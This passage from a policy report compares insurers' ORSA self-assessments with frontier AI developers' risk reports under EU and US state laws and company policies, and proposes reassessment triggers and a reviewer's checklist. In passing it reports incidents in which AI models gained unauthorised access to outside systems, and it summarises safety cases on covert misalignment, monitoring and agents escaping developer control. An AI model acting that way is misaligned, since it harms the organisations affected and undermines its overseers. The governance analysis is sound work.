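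In its EU framework, a signatory defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier needs and the criteria for accepting the remaining risk. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks.

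The model report applies the framework to one model. It includes test results, safeguards, any reports from outside evaluators, and the company's reasons for going ahead. The company must also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For example, it might write that they depend on nobody finding a general way around its filters. If somebody did, the company would have to update the report.

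California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its reporting duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A compute threshold is easy to check, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that a more efficient developer could train a dangerous model with less computing power. From 2027, a state agency will report each year on whether the thresholds need changing.

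A large developer uses the transparency report to summarise its assessment of the new model's catastrophic risks and describe how much outside evaluators took part. It sends the internal-use summary privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This summary is closer to an ORSA because it is due regularly, whether or not a model is launched. However, the law requires only a summary of "any assessment" the company makes and specifies little about what a good assessment would contain.

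### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois act closely follows California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which New York rewrote earlier that year. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

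New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The office's staff could therefore ask the department's insurance supervisors how they review an ORSA.

Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the state dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. They will also have to wait, because many of the act's duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

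The states also limit which risks count. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives California's threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Illinois uses a similar list.

### The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework but must follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule at least three times that year.

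Forlini (2026) explained the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published none of the 12 tiers (four for each model).

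OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the requirements of particular laws.

This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, because OpenAI had published a rating of "critical" for Astra, the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI may have thought its loss-of-control tiers were too exploratory to use, but it could have said so in each model's published report. The allegation is only a watchdog's reading of the law, and Ziosi notes that California has yet to decide how detailed frameworks must be.

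The timing was awkward for OpenAI because Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported three weeks earlier, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the company wanted California to strengthen the same law.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by explaining how its two methods differ, as an insurer must in its ORSA. A one-page table could have matched each rating under one framework to a tier under the other. The same problem could easily arise at Anthropic, which also handles some legal requirements in documents separate from its main policy.

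### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

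For each danger, Anthropic describes its evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether the benefits justify it. It must also report where it departed from the practices in its previous report, and review decisions made between reports to use powerful models internally. The company therefore has to revisit its earlier judgements, much as an actuary compares old estimates with actual claims.

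#### February 2026: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026. In one section, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. If AI could do researchers' work, progress in AI or weapons might become too fast for anyone to control.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

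The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Five employees initially gave a different answer. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly.

METR found other weaknesses. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company wanted to rule a danger in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

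METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had those months of experience when it wrote the report, so its conclusion, though probably right, rested on evidence that was too weak.

#### August 2026: higher risk and less certainty

The second report came out on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that staff used heavily for coding, autonomous agent work and data generation.

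The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case built on eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that the faults it knows about would do little harm. It thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its evidence is experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training badly behaved ones, and its own tests of the current models. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably keep most of the remaining faults from causing a catastrophe.

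The claim that relies on Anthropic's own tests now looks weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

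Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would otherwise. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the combined gain would be 9-fold (3 × 3), and at double the pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

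In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access to Anthropic's internal data than an ordinary reader, so its disagreement deserves some weight.

### How the reports compare with an ORSA

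| Question | ORSA | EU framework and model report | California's reports | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the whole company? | Yes | The framework does; each report covers one model | One model, or internal use | All released models and some internal ones |
| Does it look ahead? | Over the business plan, often three to five years | It estimates when models will reach the next risk tier | The law doesn't require it | It includes plans for managing risk, and a separate roadmap sets safety goals |
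| Which risks does it cover? | All material risks | Four named risks and others the company finds | Those within the legal definition | Mainly four listed threats |
| Who sets the limits? | The board, above a legal minimum | The company | The company | The company |
| How does it affect decisions? | The company must use it in strategic decisions | The company must justify releasing the model | The company must consider its assessments before release or extensive internal use | The company must say whether benefits justify the risks |
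| Who approves it? | The board | Depends on the company's framework | Depends on the company's framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board |

A company could write a satisfactory report on every model and still pose too much risk overall. In the earlier worked example, the regulator allowed each model to add 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, so a developer with eight models could add 0.08 without any of them exceeding the limit. Reporting that depends on releases can also miss models used internally. Anthropic staff were using Model 2 heavily, but the company had no plans to release it, so it would not normally have needed an EU model report.

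The AI reports also cover less about the future than an ORSA does. A developer could run its own version of the home insurer's storm test by assuming that its next model is several times as capable and that its main safeguard fails soon after launch. The EU code's estimate of when models will reach the next tier is a useful start, but a date doesn't show whether the company would be ready.

A fixed list of risks is easier to assess and lets the company examine each one in more depth. Anthropic said in February that it had chosen a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. Its policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of cybersecurity incidents. An insurer in that position would have to treat cyber risk as material and assess it directly,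 even if its policy didn't list it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version of the policy replaced this firmer limit with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to meet alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

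That is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker one against a limit on total risk. Anthropic's board could set such a limit and state publicly when the company was exceeding it because of competition. The company already promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its rivals pose similar ones.

The board has a smaller role at Anthropic than at an insurer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. Both must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose the risk anyway. This exception is sensible because executives could use that argument to justify almost anything. But under the ORSA rules, directors would have to challenge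 the assumptions in every assessment.

### What the AI reports do better

An insurer's ORSA normally goes to its board and its supervisor. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions and promises to share the full version with at least 200 employees, many of whom will know when a report overstates how well a safeguard works. The blogger thezvi had doubted that the reports would be useful, but changed position in *Anthropic Risk Report* after reading the 186 pages published in August, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

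Outside testing is also more common among AI developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that risk management standards in other industries rarely provide for third-party stress tests, while some AI developers' frameworks do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment, examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. It allowed a comparison across the four companies that none of them could have made alone.

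The review of the February report shows that outside criticism can change a report. Anthropic had written that none of the employees in its survey thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the text. A director could have raised the same objection, but only by knowing that the company had gone back to five employees about their answers.

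External reviewers' access still varies. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. If this continues, the team should be able to check the evidence in a report and look for evidence that Anthropic left out.

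### How quickly a report goes out of date

Suppose AI task horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, the rate that METR reported in November 2026. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, the horizon after m months will have grown by a factor of

2^(m / 3.6)

| Time since the assessment | Growth in task horizon |
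|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold |

A tenfold longer horizon doesn't mean ten times the risk, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, and danger also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. But a developer can't assume, as insurers do in their annual cycle, that its business will be broadly recognisable a year later.

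Writing and reviewing a report also takes time. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. The company published it 30 days later, and METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. On METR's trend, task horizons would have doubled in that time. METR was still finishing its review of the February report in late April, when Anthropic had already issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

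#### Fixed dates or triggers

Suppose a developer's best model has a task horizon of 24 hours on the day of its assessment, and the board wants a new assessment before the horizon passes 40 hours. On METR's trend that would take

3.6 × log₂(40 / 24) ≈ 2.7 months

A quarterly assessment would come about ten days late, a six-monthly one more than three months late and an annual one more than nine months late.

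Assessing more often can lower the quality of the tests. Anthropic's early policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because staff wanted to improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the tests. Staff who have too little time to draw out what a model can do may meet the deadline but report that the model is safer than it is.

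A trigger focuses effort on what has changed, but it depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that it matters. Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so the 30 days may start late.

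A company can also miss an event. One of the four incidents that Anthropic described in September had happened in January, before its first risk report. The company missed it in its original search of about 141,000 test transcripts, and staff found it only in August, after coming across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. A trigger for serious incidents would have had no effect for those seven months. Assessments on fixed dates would help only if each one included a new search for old incidents.

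A developer therefore needs both. It could publish a full assessment every six months and a short update every quarter, and reassess the affected risks whenever a trigger occurs.

#### What should count as a significant change?

The ORSA rules combine a fixed date with a trigger, a significant change in risk. For a developer, a change should count as significant if it could alter a conclusion in the last assessment. Managers could argue about that test indefinitely, so the board should also approve some automatic triggers in advance:

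| Type of change | Possible trigger | Deadline for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model's task horizon reaches twice that of the best model in the last assessment | 30 days |
| Measurement | A test that the assessment relies on becomes too easy to distinguish new models from old ones | 30 days |
| Internal powers | Models may change training data, approve code or run safety tests without a person checking each step | Before the new use begins |
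| Scale of internal use | The number of AI agents working at once grows tenfold | Before the expansion |
| Safeguards | The company removes an important safeguard, or somebody finds a reliable way around it | Before removal, or 7 days after discovery |
| Incidents | Staff discover that a model acted without authorisation on a real system, however long ago | 7 days |
| Outside events | Somebody steals a model, or attackers gain a new tool that makes misuse much easier | 7 days |

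These figures are starting points that a company could adjust after a year or two of experience. If METR's trend continues, the capability trigger would occur about three times a year. A 30-day delay is tolerable for this trigger because time horizons would grow by only about a fifth in that time.

New internal uses need an earlier assessment deadline. Suppose a model writes code for training its successor, and an engineer approves every change. The company then lets the model approve its own changes. The company has released nothing, and the model is no more capable than before, but a mistake or sabotage could now reach the next model unnoticed. An assessment 30 days later might come after the training run had finished.

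Most of these reassessments could be short because, as with an ORSA, the company could redo only the parts that the change affects. In the code example, staff would reconsider whether monitoring would catch sabotage, but could leave the analysis of biological weapons unchanged. The full assessment every six months would then have to cover slower changes, such as a gradual fall in the number of engineers who still read the code.

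## Judging whether a self-assessment is any good

A developer could reassess its risks every quarter and still do it badly. Insurance supervisors have been reading ORSAs since 2016 and keep finding some of the same faults, so a reviewer of AI assessments can learn from their findings where to look. There is much less evidence on whether a good ORSA makes an insurer safer.

### What supervisors found

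In June 2017 EIOPA (2017) published its first review of ORSAs, based on assessments by national supervisors. Most insurers had made good progress, but EIOPA found four main faults:

- Boards were not involved enough, and needed to make more use of the results in strategic decisions.
- Some assessments left out material risks.
- Insurers relied too much on the standard formula and didn't properly check whether its assumptions fitted their own business.
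- Stress tests and reverse stress tests were not good enough.

Two officials gave Irish actuaries more detail a year later in EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018). Insurers often had not linked the risks they listed to their business model or to actions managers could take. Small insurers also needed better ORSA policies and better data. Most insurers did look far enough ahead and involve the heads of their key functions. EIOPA described these findings as a general trend, so they don't show how common each fault was.

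A later review, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024), does include figures. The Isle of Man is outside the EU, but its ORSA rules closely resemble Solvency II. For the review, 93 non-life insurers that the regulator classed as low-impact completed a questionnaire. The regulator then looked more closely at ten of them, selected by risk.

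| What insurers said about their ORSA | Share |
|---|---|
| The board steered it and challenged the results | 100% |
| It included forward-looking stress tests | 98% |
| It assessed whether risk management was adequate | 72% |
| It included a reverse stress test | 71% |
| It considered capital for needs beyond the legal requirement | 52% |
| It assessed material risks in words where it had no figures | 49% |

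Every insurer that had to compare its risks with the assumptions behind its capital requirement concluded that there was no material difference. Since this answer is convenient and they all gave it, some of them probably didn't check carefully, although it may well be true for a small insurer with simple policies.

The 100% figure for board challenge is even less informative, because few companies would tell their regulator that the board had approved the ORSA without question. The regulator asked insurers to document what the directors challenged and what happened as a result, and such a record is harder to invent.

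### Which faults have lasted

The two reviews covered different companies in different ways, so they can't show a trend. They do suggest that missing content may be the easiest fault to fix. Nearly all the Isle of Man insurers ran stress tests, and EIOPA (2025) found that climate scenarios, once rare, had become common in the ORSAs it sampled.

Faults that involve judgement have lasted longer. Seven years after EIOPA's review, 29% of the Isle of Man insurers still ran no reverse stress test, and none reported a material difference from the formula's assumptions. Evidence of board challenge also remains a problem. According to William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025*, the Irish supervisor told life insurers in December 2025 that their board minutes should show robust discussion and challenge. The supervisor had reviewed operational resilience, a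 company's ability to keep running through a disruption, but the weakness is much the same.

The IAIS reports in its July 2026 note that insurers may at first treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise. They also often struggle to document how their risk appetite fits their strategy, or to show that they monitor and fix problems. ORSA reports tend to improve over several rounds, particularly when supervisors give feedback and meet the board. The note doesn't include the number of insurers with each problem.

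The IAIS warns that supervisors' staff may not fully understand the purpose of an ORSA and may therefore review similar reports inconsistently.

### Do ORSA rules change what insurers do?

Insurers' own answers are mixed. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite the American survey in which most companies reported little change and the Spanish one in which most saw great value in the ORSA. In 2016, the Spanish insurers also strongly agreed, with an average score of 4.58 out of 5, that the ORSA captured all significant risks. Supervisors gathered the evidence for EIOPA's review that same year and found risks missing. In a 2015 survey, 60% of US insurers predicted that the rules would improve how they managed emerging risks.

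A few researchers have tried to measure behaviour instead. US states adopted the ORSA rules at different times between 2013 and 2021, so they can compare newly covered insurers with uncovered ones. Suppose the share of newly covered insurers that break a consumer protection rule each year rises from 40% to 50%, while the share among other insurers rises from 20% to 23%. Researchers using this method, called difference-in-differences, assume that the share among covered insurers would also have risen 3 points without the ORSA rules, and attribute the other 7 points to those rules.

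Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, applied a version of this method to 139 listed US insurers from 2007 to 2019. They counted penalties for mistreating customers, such as overcharging them or miscalculating their claims. After the ORSA rules arrived, an insurer's chance of having at least one such violation in a year rose by 6.5 percentage points. The increase began about two years after the rules and lasted more than five years.

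Hills and colleagues think that managers had overestimated what misconduct would cost the company, and that the ORSA corrected this. One insurer's 2014 risk report, for example, rated regulatory risk as medium likelihood but low impact. They found the effect in complex companies, which had more to learn from a company-wide assessment, and in companies with earlier violations, but not in simpler companies or those with a clean record.

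An insurer sends its ORSA report only to its lead state, and the increase in violations appeared mainly in other states. This makes it less likely that the increase came from regulators using the reports to catch more violations. But the study counts only violations that regulators detected, and nobody observed the managers' reasoning, so the explanation based on that reasoning is plausible but unproven.

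Krupa (2024), in *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?*, had earlier found a more welcome effect of the same rules. Insurers significantly reduced their use of aggressive tax strategies, apparently because managers discovered risks they had underestimated. The two results are consistent if a better assessment mainly helps managers pursue the company's own interests. That should worry anyone designing a self-assessment for AI developers, because a developer might take more risk if it learned that a catastrophe would harm it less than it had feared.

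The rules also seem to have changed what insurers sell. *Risk Management, Product Offerings, and Consumer Surplus* (Ellis, Ellul and colleagues, 2025), a study of annuities, found that life insurers offered fewer risky guarantees and raised fees on their riskiest products. It concluded that these changes made the industry more stable but left customers substantially worse off.

Investors expected the ORSA rules to matter. *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption* (Eastman and Xu, 2021) found that on key dates before the ORSA act passed, investors rewarded insurers that already had company-wide risk management and penalised those that did not.

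This evidence is thin. All four studies are about the United States, three rely on the same staggered adoption of the rules, and Krupa and Xu each worked on two of the studies. None compares how often insurers failed with and without an ORSA. Together, the studies give some reason to think that a compulsory assessment can change managers' decisions, but very little reason to think that it prevents disasters.

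### The ORSA that nobody uses

The most serious failure is an ORSA that staff write for the supervisor but the rest of the business ignores. The International Actuarial Association's guide *Own Risk Solvency Assessment* (2023) recommends treating the ORSA as a set of internal processes that inform the board rather than as a regulatory requirement. EIOPA officials similarly told Irish actuaries that the process counts, not the final report.

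An ORSA can easily become a paper exercise without the company meaning to deceive anyone. The first one takes a lot of work, the deadline is fixed, and the supervisor may check mainly that it has every required heading. The following year, the quickest way to finish is to update the numbers in the old report.

A reviewer can look for that by comparing the two versions. The home insurer in the earlier example had recently begun selling cyber policies, so its description of its risks should have changed. Some repetition is reasonable in a stable business, so the reviewer should concentrate on the parts of the company that have changed and check whether the text about them has changed too.

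Another sign of a weak self-assessment is a set of scenarios that never breach a limit. With own funds of €160 million and an unchanged SCR of €100 million, the home insurer would reach its board's limit of 120% after losing €40 million. Staff could run five scenarios with losses of €5–30 million, find that the insurer passes them all, and learn almost nothing. A reviewer can quickly calculate the €40 million and check whether any scenario comes close. A very strong company might pass even severe tests, but its reverse stress test should show what would cause it to fail.

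The reviewer should also try to trace a decision back to the assessment. The home insurer bought reinsurance because of its storm test. If it had signed the contract before running the test, the ORSA would only have described a decision the company had already made. Some Irish insurers attach an "ORSA record" of the board's challenges, decisions and actions to their report, which a supervisor writing in the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Insurance Quarterly* (2021) found useful. Staff could tidy up such a record for the supervisor's benefit, so it is worth checking against the original minutes.

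Finally, the company may have bought the assessment from consultants. The IAIS says that insurers often outsource their first ORSA because they lack experience or data, and that this can stop them from building their own expertise. Outside help is sensible for a small company, provided its own staff understand the result. The reviewer could ask the home insurer's head of risk to rerun the cyber scenario with more affected customers. Someone who understands the model should be able to explain the change in capital needs without the consultant's help.

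### A reviewer's checklist

The IAIS reports that supervisors often use a structured checklist to review ORSAs. The one below adapts the insurance findings to a catastrophic-risk self-assessment.

| Defect | Sign in the document | Question for the board |
|---|---|---|
| The board did not engage | The minutes say that directors "noted" the results, and no assumption changed between draft and final version | Which assumption did you challenge, and what happened next? |
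| A material risk is missing | The list of risks matches the legal minimum, or omits the subject of a recent incident | Which risk did you come closest to including, and why did you leave it out? |
| The company relies too much on standard tests | Conclusions follow directly from benchmark scores | What could this model do that these tests would miss? |
| The stress tests are too mild | No scenario breaches a limit | What is the mildest event that would breach one? |
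| There is no reverse stress test | The report never defines failure | What would have to happen for you to stop a release or shut down a model? |
| Estimates have no visible basis | Important figures have no source, date or range | Who made this estimate, and how wrong could it be? |
| The company reused old work | Text or test results are the same although the models have changed | What have you changed your mind about since the last assessment? |
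| The assessment affected no decision | Every action is to "continue monitoring", or the decisions came first | What would you have done differently without this assessment? |
| Nobody follows up | Actions promised last time have disappeared | Which promised actions are late, and who is responsible for them? |
| Outsiders did the thinking | The text is generic and names no responsible employee | Which employee could change an assumption and rerun the analysis today? |
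| The report counts only the company's losses | It describes harm as fines, lawsuits or bad publicity | How many people could be hurt even if the company lost nothing? |

The row on standard tests adapts EIOPA's complaint about the standard formula, because a developer can rely on familiar benchmarks in much the same way. The last row comes from the misconduct study, which suggests that a company can use its assessment in real decisions and still treat other people worse.

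The questions are all open-ended because every insurer on the Isle of Man answered yes when asked about board challenge. The reviewer should put them to directors individually, without executives in the room. There probably was no debate if none of the directors can remember one, and the minutes may be unreliable if three directors each remember a different one.

A missing risk, a mild stress test or a failure to count harm to the public could reverse a report's main conclusion, so those defects deserve attention first. Reused text is only a clue that something else may be wrong. Scoring a report by counting its defects would be a mistake, because it could pass ten of the eleven checks and still leave out the risk that matters most.

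Developers would also learn what the reviewer looks for. To satisfy the reviewer, they could add one scenario that breaches a limit and say the assessment led to one small decision. The reviewer could make this harder by choosing a scenario during the review and asking staff to run it.

### Three checks on an invented report

Suppose a developer's board has set a limit of 0.01 expected catastrophes a year for all its models together. Its latest assessment includes this passage:

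> We released Model B on 3 May. We estimate that our models add 0.004 expected catastrophes a year, well within the board's limit of 0.01. We tested three scenarios: a 20% rise in attempted misuse, a one-day failure of all safeguards, and both in the same year. The estimated risk stayed within the limit in all three. As in our previous assessment, safeguards remove 95% of the added risk. The board noted these results on 12 May and asked managers to continue monitoring.

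The stress tests are too mild. If the safeguards leave 5% of the added risk and that comes to 0.004, the risk without safeguards is 0.08. A 20% rise in attempts increases the remaining risk to only 0.0048. A day without safeguards increases it to about 0.0042, and the two together bring it to about 0.005, half the limit. The reviewer can work out how many days, d, the safeguards would have to fail to reach the limit:

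0.004 + (d / 365) × (0.08 − 0.004) = 0.01

The answer is about 29 days. The effect would be the same if attempts rose to two and a half times their present number. The reviewer should ask the directors whether they knew either figure, and how quickly staff would notice that a safeguard had stopped working. A month is plausible, given that Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents.

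The 95% also needs checking, because it comes from an assessment made before the release of Model B. If the developer repeated its tests and got the same result, it can show the reviewer the new test records. If it copied the old figure, nobody knows how well the safeguards work on the new model. If they now remove only 85% of the added risk, the total would be 0.012, and the developer would already be over its limit.

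The assessment appears to have affected no decision. The board saw the results nine days after the release, then asked managers to carry on as before. If directors reply that they had discussed a draft in April, the reviewer should ask to see the draft and the minutes of that meeting, and find out whether anyone proposed a delay or a change to the safeguards.

If the developer had taken the exercise seriously, the passage might have read like this:

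> On 20 April the board postponed the release of Model B, planned for 3 May, because we had not tested our safeguards on it. New tests show that they remove 93% of the added risk, down from 95% in our previous assessment. We now estimate 0.0056 added catastrophes a year. If all safeguards failed and nobody noticed for 22 days, we would reach the board's limit, so staff now check them every week. The board approved the release on 18 May.

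This version makes the safeguards look slightly worse, but a reviewer could check it against the test records, the board's minutes and the log of weekly checks.

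## How supervisors review the reports and act on them

A reviewer who finds that a stress test is too mild or a risk is missing can ask the board about it, but a supervisor can also make the company fix it. Insurance supervisors can do this in many ways, from sending a letter to withdrawing the company's authorisation. AI authorities have fewer options, and their strongest powers are only a few months old.

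### What happens to an ORSA after it arrives

Article 36 of the European Union's 2009 directive requires supervisors to regularly review each insurer's strategies, processes and reporting, including its ORSA. They must judge the risks the insurer faces and how well it can assess them. Each supervisor decides how often and how thoroughly to review an insurer based on its size and complexity.

EIOPA (2026) published revised guidelines on the supervisory review process on 13 February, which will replace the 2015 guidelines on 30 January 2027. The draft, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025), describes how supervisors decide where to spend their time. They give each insurer an impact class from 1 to 4, based on how much harm its failure would do, and a risk class from 1 to 4, based on how badly placed it is to withstand its risks.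 They normally update both every year. In most years, supervisors may do little more than a quick check of a small, sound insurer's reports, but they should do a complete review of every insurer at least every three years.

Suppose the home insurer from the earlier example submits its next ORSA a year later. It has bought the extra reinsurance and still has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million, but it has gone from 1,000 cyber customers to 2,000.

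The supervisor's staff first check that the report is complete, then compare its figures with the insurer's regulatory returns and published accounts, a step the IAIS recommends. The ORSA's projections start from own funds of €168 million, while the returns show €160 million. The insurer explains that it forgot to subtract an €8 million dividend. The mistake is small, but it overstates today's solvency ratio by eight percentage points and distorts every later year of the projection.

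Next they compare the report with last year's. The cyber scenario still assumes that one software flaw would affect 300 customers, although the insurer now has twice as many.

They also compare the insurer with others of similar size and type. The IAIS suggests looking at which risks each company ranks highest, which stress tests it runs and whether the tests match the risks. Three similar insurers assume that a flaw would affect 30–40% of their cyber customers, while the home insurer now assumes 15%. The lower figure may be right, because the insurer's board stopped sales to users of one popular software package. The supervisor can't tell from the comparison alone, so it asks how many customers use each package. Six hundred customers turn out to share a payment program that nobody at the insurer had considered. At €50,000 each, the loss would be €30 million instead of €15 million.

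The supervisor then meets the board and asks who decided that 300 was still the right number. According to the IAIS, such meetings make insurers pay more attention to the ORSA and show supervisors how insurers manage risk in practice. If the answers are poor, the supervisor can inspect the company on site, but must let it respond to the written conclusions.

After the review, the supervisor typically sends the insurer a formal letter on the strengths and weaknesses of its ORSA, and keeps a more detailed memo for its own staff. Under EIOPA's draft, the supervisor should also put any specific measures in writing, with a deadline where appropriate, and check that the insurer carries them out. In this case, the letter might give the home insurer two months to redo the cyber scenario. Whoever reviews the next year's ORSA should start with that letter.

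### The ladder of intervention

Most weaknesses need no more than a letter and a deadline. For the rest, EIOPA wants supervisors to follow a "ladder of intervention", with tougher measures as the problem worsens or the insurer fails to fix it. The Solvency II Association's *Solvency 2 News, March 2026* (2026), which reproduces the final report's summary, confirms that EIOPA kept the ladder after the consultation.

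A supervisor's milder options include asking for more frequent reports, demanding a new ORSA outside the normal cycle and requiring the insurer to improve its governance. From 2027 those improvements can include removing the head of a key function. EIOPA's draft recommends some of these measures for an insurer that still meets its SCR but looks likely to fall below it. The warning signs include a sharp drop in the solvency ratio, critical remarks from the auditors and doubts about the board.

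Another warning sign is a ratio below the limit the insurer set for itself. The home insurer's board chose 120%, so a ratio of 115% could lead the supervisor to step in early even though the insurer still had more capital than the law requires. An insurer with a limit of 105% would attract less attention at the same ratio, which gives boards a reason to set their limits low. The draft deals with this by letting supervisors challenge the limit. An AI authority that used developers' own risk limits as triggers would need the same power.

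In extreme cases, supervisors can restrict dividends, temporarily stop life insurance customers from cashing in their policies, or replace directors. They withdraw an insurer's authorisation only as a last resort, because the decision is hard to reverse and also affects policyholders.

#### When a supervisor can demand more capital

A capital add-on increases an insurer's SCR. Article 37 allows one only in exceptional circumstances, after a supervisory review, and on one of these grounds:

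- The insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions of the standard formula, and requiring an internal model would be inappropriate, has not worked or will take time.
- The insurer's internal model doesn't capture some measurable risks well enough, and the insurer has failed to correct it in time.
- The insurer's governance is so far below the required standard that it can't properly identify and manage its risks, and other measures are unlikely to put this right soon enough.
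- The SCR no longer fits the insurer's risks because of special rules for valuing long-term business. The 2009 text did not include this ground, but EIOPA's *Statistical update CAO* lists it with the other three.

The supervisor must give its reasons, review the add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has fixed the problem. An add-on imposed on either of the first two grounds must bring the SCR back to the 99.5% standard. An add-on for bad governance must instead be proportionate to the risks that the failings create.

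#### How a weak ORSA can lead to an add-on

The ORSA does not set a capital requirement, but Article 45(7) lets a supervisor adjust the SCR under Article 37. An ORSA can lead to such an adjustment in two ways.

First, it can supply the evidence. The home insurer's new scenario shows a €30 million loss that the standard formula leaves out. Following EIOPA's example of a ladder, the supervisor could ask the insurer to replace some of the formula's parameters with its own, then to develop an internal model, and consider an add-on if neither worked. It could not simply copy the €30 million. If cyber losses had nothing to do with the insurer's other risks, the combined requirement would be

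√(100² + 30²) ≈ €104 million

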